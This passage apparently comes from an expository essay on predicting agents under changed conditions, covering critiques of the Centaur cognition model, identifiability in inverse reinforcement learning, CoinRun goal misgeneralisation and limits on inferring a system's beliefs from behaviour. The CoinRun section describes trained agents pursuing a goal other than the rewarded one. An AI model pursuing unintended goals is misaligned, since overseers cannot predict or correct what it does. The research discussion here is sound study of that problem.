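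Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text that Centaur reads in four tasks on which it had done especially well. When they deleted the instructions, or replaced them with an order to always choose the letter J, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. When they deleted everything except the participant's key presses, it still outperformed those models on two. Its predictions were always best with the original text, so the context did matter. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial regularities in the data.

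The false order is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do, and if the record shows her pressing other keys, a good prediction is that she will keep ignoring the order. The test that supplied only key presses is stronger evidence. On two tasks, a model given no information about the options or rewards outperformed models designed for those tasks. A good score on such tasks is therefore little evidence that a model has captured how people respond to options and rewards. Ding told Live Science that such shortcuts may go undetected when the training and test data have the same statistical distribution. A new participant in an old experiment is a new case from the same environment, like days 81 to 100 at the junction.

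Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of cognition at all. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur offers no mechanism and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, even if people hadn't produced them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that comparing outputs alone may make a cognitive system and a non-cognitive one look equivalent. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol.

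Friedman could accept the first two objections and still use Centaur, since neither shows that its predictions are wrong. Namazova and colleagues partly agree with him. They note that the program AlphaFold predicts the structure of proteins without modelling how they fold, and they would accept an opaque simulator of people if it behaved as people do. But they object that Centaur doesn't yet do so reliably. The differences in memory and reaction times are also differences in behaviour, so they raise the same kind of problem.

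*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) shows that even a small language model can fit familiar experiments well. The researchers trained 14 models, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters, on the same data. When they let training adjust more parameters, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match a rebuilt Centaur on new participants. The larger models were better only on experiments outside the training data, so tests on new participants alone would not have shown their advantage.

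A model that predicts choices without a theory can still help researchers find one. Binz and colleagues asked another language model to explain participants' choices in an experiment where people chose between two products rated by four experts. They turned one of its explanations into a formula, then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula did not. In these cases, people had followed a more reliable expert instead of the majority. After the researchers adjusted the formula to allow for this, it fitted the data about as well as Centaur. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents built theories from experiments on participants simulated by Centaur, and the researchers then tested the theories on ten experiments with people. According to the paper's subtitle, such theories can generalise to humans, which would make Centaur useful for research even if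 it is a poor stand-in for a person in some tasks.

### How hard the tests were

| Test | What changed | What the model had to beat | Evidence about the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | A new way to travel | An official forecast, probably inflated | None |
| School subsidy | A new payment | No rival model | None |
| Certainty equivalents | Other people, often other gambles | Two learning algorithms | None |
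| Footballers | Pitch to laboratory | No rival model | None |
| Response times | Related choices, new consumers | Models fitted to choices alone | Response times |
| Centaur | New participants, stories and tasks | Specialised models | None in Centaur, some in its rivals |

The as-if models succeeded where researchers could describe the change in terms the models already contained, such as minutes, pesos or prizes, and where people went on valuing these things as before. None of the successes involved a change like the one that made the Phillips curve fail, when people learned what the government was doing and adjusted to it.

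Evidence is mixed on whether modelling people's decision procedures improves prediction. Response times improved forecasts, but only for modest changes and in comparison with models that used less information. Some of the models that Centaur outperformed describe how people learn from reward step by step, so a procedural model can predict worse if it describes the wrong steps or if its parameters come from too different a task. In the card-sorting test, a specialised model predicted best. A better test would fit an as-if model and a procedural model to the same people's choices, then change something that only the procedural model includes, such as the time people have to decide.

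## Inferring a reward function from a system's behaviour

People can often demonstrate a task, such as driving in traffic, without being able to specify its goal precisely for a machine, so engineers try to infer the goal from the demonstration. Researchers can try the same with a trained AI system when they see what it does but do not know what goal, if any, it pursues. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, relate the problem of inferring goals to the Lucas critique. Any goal that fits an agent's behaviour is enough to imitate the agent in its current environment, but we may need the particular goal it has to predict what it will do in a changed one.

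### Rewards in a Markov decision process

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. In the version that Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) use in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, it has these parts:

- a set of states *s*, which describe the situations the agent can be in
- a set of actions *a*
- transition probabilities τ, also called the dynamics, which give the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to each possible next state *s*′
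- a reward function *R*, which assigns a number *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) to each such step
- a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards.

A policy π is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or the probability of each action if the agent chooses at random. If the agent receives rewards *r*₀, *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, its return is

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

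An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return from every state.

The two drivers at the junction fit this model if each day is one step and the state is the price a driver last paid, low or high. The actions are left and right. For the first 100 days, turning right leads to the low price and turning left to the high one. On day 101 the transitions change, but the states and actions stay the same. Suppose a driver gets a reward of 1 whenever he pays the low price and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor is 0.99. If the prices never changed, always turning right would have a return of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, and always turning left would have a return of 0.

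### Several rewards for one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that makes a given policy, or a record of actions, optimal, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a good policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, wanted to use the inverse method to teach machines from demonstrations and to find out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they also thought that a reward function often describes behaviour much more concisely than a policy does.

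A reward function fits an observed policy if, in every state, the return from the observed action is at least as high as the return from taking any other action once and then going back to the policy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that these conditions are linear inequalities in the rewards, so an observer who knows the environment and the policy can compute the whole set of reward functions that fit.

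A reward of zero for everything always fits an agent's behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal, just as a utility function that gave every basket the same number would fit any purchases. Watching the agent in more environments never rules it out. Amin and Singh therefore do not require an algorithm to recognise an agent with a constant reward, since such an agent may act exactly as one with some other goal would.

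Excluding constant rewards leaves many others. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This does not help with the drivers. The "low price" reward gives 1 for paying the low price and the "turning right" reward gives 1 for turning right, so before the swap a right turn scores exactly one point more than a left turn under either reward.

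| Turn and price paid | "Low price" | "Turning right" | When it can happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, low | 1 | 1 | Before the swap |
| Left, high | 0 | 0 | Before the swap |
| Right, high | 0 | 1 | After the swap |
| Left, low | 1 | 0 | After the swap |

Before the swap, the two rewards agree on every possible outcome, so each policy has the same return under both. After the swap, they disagree on every possible outcome. Turning left is now optimal under the "low price" reward, while turning right is still optimal under the "turning right" reward.

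A recovered reward therefore carries over to new dynamics only if it is correct about the steps those dynamics allow, apart from differences that never affect the best policy. The old record contains no evidence about steps that never occurred, so the observer has to assume something about the reward. Amin and Singh assume that it depends only on the state. If the states record only prices, the observer cannot express a reward for turning right, which leaves only the reward for low prices. If they also record which station the driver used, both rewards are possible. The driver's behaviour is the same in both descriptions, so the observer's conclusion depends on the choice of states.

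### Harmless and harmful differences

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every reward, makes no difference to what a perfect maximiser does if its task has no end. The same is true of the utilities inferred from choices among gambles.

In 1999 Ng and his colleagues described a larger class of changes that preserve the best policy, called potential shaping. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

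*R*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

If the agent passes through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the change adds this to its return:

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + …

The γΦ(*s*₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(*s*₁) in the second, and the same happens at every later step. After *n* steps, only γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀) is left, and with finitely many states γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) shrinks to zero as *n* grows. The return of every policy from *s*₀ therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(*s*₀), so the best policy is still the best. The argument doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so it holds in any environment where the agent receives the extra reward at each step.

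The two accounts of market stalls that economists could not tell apart differ by potential shaping. On the second account, opening a stall cost 10 more, each year's profit was 1 higher and the resale value was 10 higher. Owners valued money a year away at 90% of money today. Suppose Φ is −10 for someone who has a stall and 0 for someone who does not. The reward for the year of opening then changes by 0.9 × (−10) − 0 = −9, which is the extra profit of 1 minus the extra cost of 10. The reward for keeping the stall changes by 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1, and the reward for selling it by 0.9 × 0 + 10 = 10. The accounts still differ by potential shaping if there is a flat grant for opening a stall, but not if there is a subsidy of half the opening cost.

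Skalse and colleagues also describe S′-redistribution, which changes the rewards for particular next states but keeps the average reward for each state and action the same under the current dynamics. Suppose the right-hand station is cheaper on nine days out of ten, and drivers can't see the prices before they turn. With the "low price" reward, a right turn is worth 0.9 on average and a left turn 0.1. A driver who gets 0.9 for turning right and 0.1 for turning left, whatever he pays, will make the same choices. An observer who sees drivers turn right and pay the high price still can't tell the two rewards apart, because the drivers' choices depend only on the averages.

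For a perfect maximiser in a task without end, these differences have the following effects:

| How the two rewards differ | Same best policy under new dynamics? | Same best policy with a new discount factor? |
|---|---|---|
| Units or a constant | Yes | Yes |
| Potential shaping | Yes | Not always |
| S′-redistribution | Not always | Yes |

Skalse and colleagues recommend asking, for each use of a reward, whether all the rewards that fit the data give the same answer. An engineer who wants a machine to copy the drivers in the old environment can use either "low price" or "turning right" as the reward, but an analyst predicting day 101 needs to know which one is right. Skalse and colleagues also prove that if a quantity is too ambiguous for a purpose, so is everything that can be computed from it. So if two rewards lead to the same policy, no analysis of that policy can tell them apart.

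### Evidence from several environments

An agent's behaviour in a second environment can reveal information about its reward function that its behaviour in the first does not. Cao and colleagues prove this for agents that usually choose the better action but sometimes choose a worse one. The probability of each action is proportional to exp(*Q*/λ), where *Q* is the action's expected return, including a bonus for keeping later choices random, and λ measures how random the choices are. McFadden used the same formula for commuters, with immediate utilities instead of returns.

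Suppose an observer knows λ, γ, the dynamics and the agent's exact policy. Cao and colleagues show that the rewards that fit are exactly those of the form

*R*(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a*|*s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ × (the average of *v*(*s*′) over next states),

where *v* can be any function of the state. For each *v* there is one such reward, and *v* is then the value an optimal agent with that reward would expect from each state. With *n* states and *k* actions, there are *nk* rewards to find. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers, and *n* quantities remain free. A stall owner can have a stall or not, and has two options in each case, so behaviour supplies two numbers about four rewards. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to much more general sets of states and actions. With fixed dynamics,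 the remaining ambiguity consists of potential shaping and arbitrary changes to rewards for steps that have no chance of occurring.

Cao and colleagues consider two agents with the same reward but different discount factors or dynamics. If these differ enough, at most one reward fits both agents, apart from an added constant. Suppose people in another town have the same payoffs from market stalls but value money a year away at 80% of its face value. On the second account, someone who opens a stall and sells it after a year pays 10 extra and gets back 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 9. The second account therefore implies fewer new stalls in this town than the first does, so counting new stalls can distinguish the two accounts.

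Different dynamics can have the same effect. Suppose storms on one stretch of coast destroy one stall in five each year before the owner can sell it. For someone planning to sell after a year, the extra income is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 8.2 on average, again less than the extra cost. The extra 10 is resale value, so owners get it only if they sell. If they also received it when a storm destroyed the stall, potential shaping would not change behaviour even here. Cao and colleagues attach rewards to states and actions in the same way, which is why behaviour under new transitions can distinguish between reward functions that behaviour under the old ones could not.

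In practice, the two situations have to differ substantially. If storms destroyed only one stall in a thousand, the extra income would be worth 9.991, and the economist would need an enormous sample to notice the difference. Cao and colleagues note that when the two environments are nearly alike in the relevant way, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward. If no reward fits both agents, the economist learns that some assumption is false, for instance that the two towns have the same payoffs.

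Amin and Singh let the experimenter choose the environments. If she can impose any transitions on a fixed set of states and actions, she can recover a non-constant reward, apart from its units, with a small, logarithmic number of experiments. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's gambles show roughly why so few are needed. She can make one action lead to a middling state for certain and another lead to the best or the worst state with probabilities she sets. Each choice the agent makes halves the range in which the middling state's reward can lie, so ten choices fix it to about a thousandth of the whole range. If she must choose from a given list of environments, picking the most informative one at each stage is close to the best strategy.

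More recent work examines how few environments are enough to infer a reward function. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analyses two or three experts with different dynamics or discount factors, and finds that one degree of freedom always remains if one observes only their policies. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a proof that a reward can transfer even if the data do not fully identify it, provided the environments' transition matrices are linearly independent. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives algorithms for choosing which dynamics to observe, with guarantees about how many demonstrations they need.

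One outside fact can sometimes replace the second environment. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* credits van der Laan and colleagues with a 2026 result that the reward is identified exactly if the expected reward under some known policy is zero in every state. Receipts showing that used stalls sell for 5 would serve the same purpose, because they fix the payoffs of someone who sells any stall he has and never opens one.

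An engineer can put the same AI system into many environments, which is harder with people. But these results all assume that the agent pursues the same reward in every environment and acts either optimally or with a known kind of randomness. The driver who turns right out of habit does not meet this condition. If we watch him after the swap and assume that he is a maximiser, we will conclude that he likes turning right, even if he wants cheap fuel and has not noticed the change.

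### Separating the planner from the reward

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops the assumption of rationality. It describes a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows only the policy has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

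Suppose an observer knows that a driver will turn right at the junction every day, whatever the prices. At least four pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for turning right, 0 for turning left |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for turning right, 0 for turning left |
| Turns right whatever the reward is | 0 for everything |
| Trusts an old tip and never checks the prices | 1 for paying the low price, 0 otherwise |

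Armstrong and Mindermann construct the first three for any policy. Their maximiser considers only the immediate reward, which for this reward function is also optimal in the long run. They also prove that for any reward function and any policy, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. One such planner ignores its input and always returns the observed policy. Observing the agent in more environments does not solve the problem, because its planner can be biased in all of them.

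The consequences could be serious for a machine meant to help the driver. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that if the machine knows nothing about the reward, then for any policy it follows, there is some reward under which its loss compared with the best policy is at least half the worst possible loss.

Preferring the simplest pair does not solve the problem, because the first three pairs in the table are among the simplest that fit and tell us nothing about what the driver wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying a pair's planner to its reward produces the policy and takes very little extra code, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The first three pairs need hardly more code than the policy. For the first, a program gives one point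 to whatever the policy would do and then picks the action with the most points.

Simplicity also fails to distinguish a goal from its opposite. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a few more symbols, so every sensible account of what someone wants has an almost equally short counterpart in which he wants the opposite and consistently works against himself. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, counting a program's running time as well as its length does not help.

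These results apply to programming languages in which such small operations are short, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that somebody could design a language to favour any particular pair. They also conjecture that the sensible pair for a human being is more complex than the empty ones, because it has to include how strongly each bias affects each decision, and because people from different cultures, or the same person on different days, disagree about what counts as a mistake. This may not hold for every agent. For a chess program that searches for winning moves, the search and the goal of winning may be the shortest description of its play. Simplicity would then give no strong reason to reject the right pair, but a、pair that combined the goal of losing with a search for the moves worst suited to that goal would be almost as simple.

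To choose between the pairs, an observer needs assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody can derive them from behaviour alone. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so they must share some of these assumptions. One method the article cites starts with a planner that is rational apart from random errors, then adjusts it to fit a person's systematic mistakes.

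Their example of Alice playing poker against Bob shows how such an assumption works. Alice has a strong hand that loses only if Bob holds both remaining tens, and he has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and take his confidence to mean that he has the tens. The two rewards are exact opposites. If she also called when she could see that Bob had a weak hand, most of us would conclude that she wanted the money. We would be assuming that people act sensibly on what they can see, which is a claim about her planner.

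Friedman could reply that an economist does not need to choose between the pairs, because all four predict that the driver will turn right. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this much, since they assume that the observer can already predict everything the person does. The choice matters when somebody wants to act on the driver's behalf, or when his planner changes. After the swap, a navigation system that takes him where he wants to go should choose the left-hand station if the fourth pair is correct, and the right-hand one if the first is. If a friend persuades him to start checking prices, only the fourth pair gives a reason to expect him to turn left. Engineers routinely change an AI system's planner by training it further or giving it more time to search.

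### Errors in the assumed planner

Most methods of inverse reinforcement learning avoid this problem by assuming a particular planner. The assumption is never exactly right for people, so it matters how much an error in it distorts the inferred reward function.

Suppose an observer assumes that drivers take their preferred turn 90% of the time. Before the swap, she thinks it 99 times as likely that the habitual driver wants a low price as that he likes turning right. After the swap, he keeps turning right. On her assumption, each right turn is nine times as likely if he likes turning right as if he wants a low price (90% against 10%), so after three days the odds are 729 to 99, or about 7 to 1, in favour of the wrong reward. After five days they are about 600 to 1. He makes the same mistake every day, but she treats each turn as independent evidence, so more data make her more confident in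 the wrong reward.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares assumptions about an agent's planner, meaning how it chooses actions given a reward, by which errors in them still lead to a reward with the right best policies. Assuming that the agent is perfectly optimal tolerates no error, while assuming that it is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that it chooses better actions with higher probability according to an exponential formula, tolerates many kinds. This is a good reason to assume Boltzmann rationality, but doing so does not protect an observer against every systematic mistake. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that even a very mild error in the assumed planner can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

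The same goes for errors about the environment or the discount factor. An observer who has the two stations' prices the wrong way round will infer from 100 right turns that drivers like to pay more. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a wide class of planners is vulnerable to such errors, and links this to the ambiguities described above. The inference is not robust to wrong dynamics if S′-redistribution leaves the planner's behaviour unchanged, or to a wrong discount factor if potential shaping does.

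The stalls show why this is true of the discount factor. Suppose owners value next year's money at 80%, but the economist thinks they value it at 90%. Compare the first account with a new one in which opening costs 10 more, yearly profit is 2 higher and the resale value is 10 higher. For the owners, the extra income is worth 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 10, which equals the extra cost, so they behave the same way on both accounts and the economist infers the same payoffs whichever is true. At her 90%, however, the extra income is worth 11, which makes opening a stall more attractive on the new account, so the payoffs she infers must be wrong for at least one of the two accounts.

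People often care a great deal about a delay from today to tomorrow and much less about the same delay next year, which no constant discount factor can represent. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows that, unless such a person's discount over the first step happens to equal a constant γ, every reward has a counterpart that leads them to behave in the same way but has different best policies for someone with the constant discount factor γ. An adviser who wanted to recommend what a more consistent version of the person would do could not infer this from behaviour, even if she knew exactly how the person discounted.

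A researcher can guard against some of these errors by inferring a reward from behaviour in several environments and using it to predict behaviour in another that she has held back. If the prediction fails, something in her model is wrong, but she can't tell whether it is the reward, the planner or the agent's beliefs about its environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study this ambiguity in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. If the prediction succeeds, any other combination of reward and planner that implies the same behaviour in all of these environments fits the results equally well.

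## Predicting trained systems in new conditions

Engineers who train a system by reinforcement learning may not know what it will pursue in a new environment, even though they wrote its reward function. The ambiguity that stops an observer from inferring a reward also affects training. Several goals may lead to behaviour that earns the maximum reward in the training environment, and then the reward doesn't favour learning one of them over the others.

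### The coin at the end of the level

In the standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained neural networks to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earned 10 points and nothing else earned any. The training levels varied a great deal, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent learned to reach it reliably.

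The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that in a new environment the agent keeps its skills but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

"Wants the coin" and "goes right" had fitted the agent's behaviour equally well because they implied the same run in every training level. In those levels, going right always led to the coin and was the only way to reach it, so an agent of either kind would have earned the full 10 points.

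At least two explanations remained after the researchers moved the coin, since the agent might have been heading for the wall. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers made the end wall passable.

| | Training levels | Coin moved | Wall passable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the coin | right-hand end | wherever the coin is | wherever the coin is |
| Goes to the wall | right-hand end | right-hand end | stops at the wall |
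| Goes right | right-hand end | right-hand end | through the wall |
| The trained agent | right-hand end | usually the right-hand end | through the wall |

The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. A second part of the system, the critic, had learned during training to estimate how many points were still to come. Its estimate was highest just before the wall, whether or not a coin was visible. The critic's estimates therefore fitted "goes to the wall", while the agent's movements fitted "goes right".

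An agent's score may not show what it is pursuing. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels. This is weak evidence that it was trying to get the coin and often failing, because a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. A player who crosses the whole level often runs into the coin by accident. *CoinRun* attributes the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and notes that the agent kept moving to the right, past the coin.

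Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent go for the coin much more often in the test. In those training levels, an agent that ran to the end could miss the coin, so the two goals no longer earned the same reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that agents trained with the coin placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level went on to find coins anywhere.

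Engineers can find it hard to tell in advance how much variety in training is enough. In another game, a mouse learned to find cheese that always lay in the top right-hand corner of a maze. When training placed the cheese anywhere in a small region around that corner, the mouse still headed for the corner. It stopped doing so only when the region was quite large. The right goal is not always clear either. The researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, and it went for the gem 89% of the time. The training reward was the same whether the engineers wanted the agent to find yellow things or lines, but its choice of the gem was correct only for the first goal.

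In a third game, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. When the researchers tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were now useless. A key's value depended on how scarce keys were, much as the slope of the Phillips curve depended on what people expected the central bank to do.

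Claiming that an agent "pursues" the wrong goal requires a way to tell this from incompetence. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path. The first takes the probability that an agent with a given goal would follow that path, and averages it over possible goals. The second averages over arbitrary rules for moving, which need not serve any goal. They tested this on a small board where any square could be the goal. One simulated agent walked to where the goal had been in training, and its path was millions of times as probable under the first explanation as under the second. Another agent had memorised its moves and got stuck when it started from a different square. They calculated a probability of about 7% that this agent had a goal.

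This behavioural test yields an as-if claim that some goal describes the path better than a goalless rule does. The result also depends on the prior probability of each goal and each rule. Langosco and colleagues accept that these probabilities are hard to choose well and that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments.

### When behaviour rules out an action

In CoinRun, prediction failed because the agent's goal was not the one its training rewarded. Bellot and colleagues ask how much an observer can predict when she does know the goal. They make three main assumptions:

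- The system takes the action with the highest expected utility, and the observer can measure that utility.
- In the training environment, the system has correct beliefs about what each action leads to. They call this grounding.
- The observer has data on the results of every action, including those the system seldom takes.

Bellot and colleagues represent the system's beliefs by a causal model, a set of rules that determine each variable from other variables and hidden factors. They mean this as an as-if model too.

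Their example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and wants as many patients as possible to recover. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which in this example is either 0 or 1. In training, treatment 0 works for 40% of patients and treatment 1 for 60%, so the system prescribes treatment 1. A hospital now wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that the system might have:

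| Share of patients who recover | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| In training, on both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, on the first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, on the second model | 80% | 40% |

A system with the first model will prescribe treatment 1 to the new patients, and a system with the second will prescribe treatment 0. But the two models make the same predictions about everything that happens in training, including how often patients with each blood pressure recover on each treatment.

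The models can disagree because only 40% of patients in training had a blood pressure of 1. All of them recovered on treatment 1 and half of them on treatment 0, and the second drug changes nothing for them. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond to either treatment when their blood pressure is 1. In the first model, treatment 1 would cure two-thirds of them and treatment 0 would cure none. In the second, treatment 0 would cure them all and treatment 1 would cure none.

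Given the same figures, the system's expected cure rate among the new patients must lie between 40% and 100% for treatment 1 and between 20% and 80% for treatment 0, depending on what it believes about the unseen 60%. The preference gap, which is the expected success of treatment 1 minus that of treatment 0, can therefore be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and as high as 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Since this range includes both positive and negative numbers, the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

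Bellot and colleagues call a system weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one action, because some other action is better under every model that fits the data. The system is strongly predictable if she can rule out all actions but one. With two treatments, the two definitions are equivalent, but with ten, she might rule out a dangerous one without knowing which of the other nine the system will choose.

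They also prove exactly when the data rule out an action in situations like this one. Let *p* be the share of training patients whose blood pressure was already 1, and let *a* and *b* be the shares of those patients who recover on treatments 1 and 0. The lowest possible preference gap is

*p*(*a* − *b*) − (1 − *p*).

The first term is the advantage of treatment 1 among patients like those already seen. The second allows for the worst case, in which every other patient would recover only on treatment 0. If the result is positive, no system that meets the assumptions will prescribe treatment 0. Here the result is 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) − 0.6 = −0.4. If *p* had been 0.9, with the same recovery rates, it would have been 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35, and the observer could have ruled out treatment 0. With these rates, the result is positive only if *p* is above two-thirds. If a condition hardly ever occurred in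 training, the observer can rule out almost nothing about what the system will do in it, however many patients they have watched.

The worst case may be far-fetched. The bounds allow for every model that fits the data, and a doctor may know enough about the two treatments to rule out most of those models. Suppose she knows that blood pressure in training was unrelated to anything else that affects recovery. The patients with a blood pressure of 1 are then representative of the rest, so the gap is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and a system whose model includes this fact will prescribe treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues show that even a weaker assumption of this kind narrows the bounds. Data from a system trained in several environments can also narrow them.

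Relaxing the original assumptions widens it:

| What the observer can assume | Treatment 1 may seem worse by up to | Treatment 0 may seem worse by up to |
|---|---|---|
| All three assumptions hold | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| The system's beliefs are slightly wrong | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| The system pursues a substitute for recovery, present in at least 90% of recoveries | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| The system pursues something with no known link to recovery | 1 | 1 |

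In the last row, the observer knows nothing about what the system will do. CoinRun is a reason to take the third and fourth rows seriously. The agent reliably collected the coin in training, but engineers who assumed that it wanted the coin would have been wrong.

The observer also has to know what will change. If the system learns that blood pressure will behave differently, but not how, no data from training can rule out any action. Knowing how common each blood pressure will be helps, but it isn't always enough. Bellot and colleagues consider moving the medical system to older patients, 90% of whom have a blood pressure of 1, and their bounds still don't exclude either treatment.

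Some questions about a system's beliefs can't be settled by observing its behaviour. On one definition, a system intends to treat a patient fairly if, according to its own model, the patient would do equally well after the same treatment had he belonged to another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that behaviour can never show either that a system violates this condition or that it comes close to meeting it. The condition depends on what the system believes would have happened to the same patient in circumstances that did not occur, and we can infer almost nothing about those beliefs from its behaviour.

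### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Bellot and colleagues assume that a system's behaviour follows from one coherent model of the world. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used planetary orbits to test whether good predictions are evidence of such a model. Johannes Kepler predicted orbits accurately because he had found that they were ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a law of gravity, which also applied to problems that Kepler's geometry didn't cover. The researchers asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

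They simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting suns and trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict each next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet hadn't moved.

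The researchers then trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet instead of its position. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to

*m*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and *r* is the distance between them. If the network had been using something like this law to predict orbits, a few examples should have been enough. They gave it the true forces at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

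In a larger version of the test, they searched for the formula that best described the network's predicted forces in each of five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. In one, the force was a cosine of a cosine of a mass and did not depend on distance at all. For comparison, they gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search recovered Newton's law from its predictions all five times.

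Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it applied a different law to each sample. This conclusion may be too strong, since a search for a formula will return one even if the predictions follow no simple law. But the odd formulas are good evidence that the network did not carry Newton's law over to the new task.

The training data gave the network little reason to learn Newton's law. The researchers left out the pull between planets because it is tiny, so every planet in the simulation followed a fixed ellipse, and Kepler's geometry was enough for a perfect score. They got nearly identical results with pairs of bodies of similar mass, but those bodies also move in ellipses. In both cases, Newton's law and a good rule for ellipses implied the same positions, just as "minimises fuel cost" and "always turns right" implied the same turns. The experiment shows that accurate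 prediction does not require Newton's law, but it leaves open whether a network would find the law if its training included orbits that only the law could predict.

The researchers found a similar pattern with the board game Othello. Networks trained on records of games almost always proposed legal moves. When the researchers trained one further to draw the board after a series of moves, it often made mistakes, but the board it drew often allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The network had recovered as much of the position as it needed for its original training task.

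What a network learns also depends on how it is built. Vafa and colleagues mention work from 2023 in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in recovered the law of gravity from orbits. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the transformer failed to recover it.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three leading language models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each received a planet's coordinates at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, without being told that those ten values were forces. Most of their predictions for the other moments were poor. These models had certainly read about Newton's law, so knowing a law doesn't guarantee that a model will apply it to unlabelled numbers. Newer models may do better.

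### Utilities fitted to language models' answers

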